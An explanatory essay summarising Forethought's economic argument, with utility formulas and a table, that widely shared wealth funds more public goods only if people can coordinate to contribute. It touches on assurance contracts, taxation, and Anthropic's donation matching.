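Suppose 1,000 rich people each have $1 billion to spare. Each gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on a monument to themselves, and 0.01 units from a dollar anyone spends on curing malaria. Acting separately, they would all build monuments. But if they all agree to fund malaria research instead, each person's dollar is matched by the other 999, and the resulting $1,000 gives that person 10 units of satisfaction, ten times what the monument would. With only 50 people, the same agreement would give each person half a unit per dollar, so they would still prefer monuments.

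One person who owned everything would have nobody to make this deal with. Forethought illustrates the point with $100 trillion and 10 billion people, each of whom has satisfaction of

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on basic needs, *y* is what they spend on private projects, and *g* is the total everyone spends on the shared cause. A dollar for the shared cause is worth almost nothing to a person who gives alone. If all 10 billion people give a dollar, the combined gift is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar for a private project.

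This assumes that people never tire of private projects. If they do, a very rich owner eventually runs out of better uses for the money and gives some away. The last column of the table applies Forethought's equations to such a case, with satisfaction equal to √*x* + 0.5√*g* and either one owner or 100.

| Who holds the wealth | Share spent on the cause if private projects never lose their appeal | Share spent on the cause if all spending gradually loses its appeal |
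|---|---|---|
| One person | 0% | 20% |
| Many people, each deciding alone | 0% | 0.2% |
| Many people who all contribute | 99% | 96% |

Widely shared wealth therefore pays for the most in both cases, but only if people can get each other to contribute. If they can't, a single owner may give more than a large group would.

Whether concentrated wealth would fund more public goods depends on what people want. If each person wanted a fixed amount for themselves and willingly gave away the rest, one owner would keep that amount once and 100 owners would keep it 100 times, so concentrated wealth could fund more. If people always gave the same fraction of their income, the distribution of wealth would not change the total given. Forethought thinks people give this way today, since few give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective.

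The hard part of funding public goods is getting everyone to contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying. Forethought looked at several cleverer contracts and found similar problems, so it favours spreading power widely and letting elected governments tax people for causes they vote for. Voters could still choose a bad cause, or prefer one that helps only their own country. Most American proposals for public dividends, for example, would help only the United States.

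Forethought also considers a stranger reason why even a single ruler might give generously. If the universe contains many people who think like the ruler, then the ruler's decision to give to a cause they all value is evidence that the others are probably giving too. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and a ruler who rejected that theory would not have this reason to give.

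Anthropic's matching scheme is a modest, practical way to make people contribute together, because all shareholders bear the cost of the shares the company adds. A tax could spread the cost much further. If everyone in the world paid 0.28% of their income to end extreme poverty, someone earning $50,000 would owe $140 a year.
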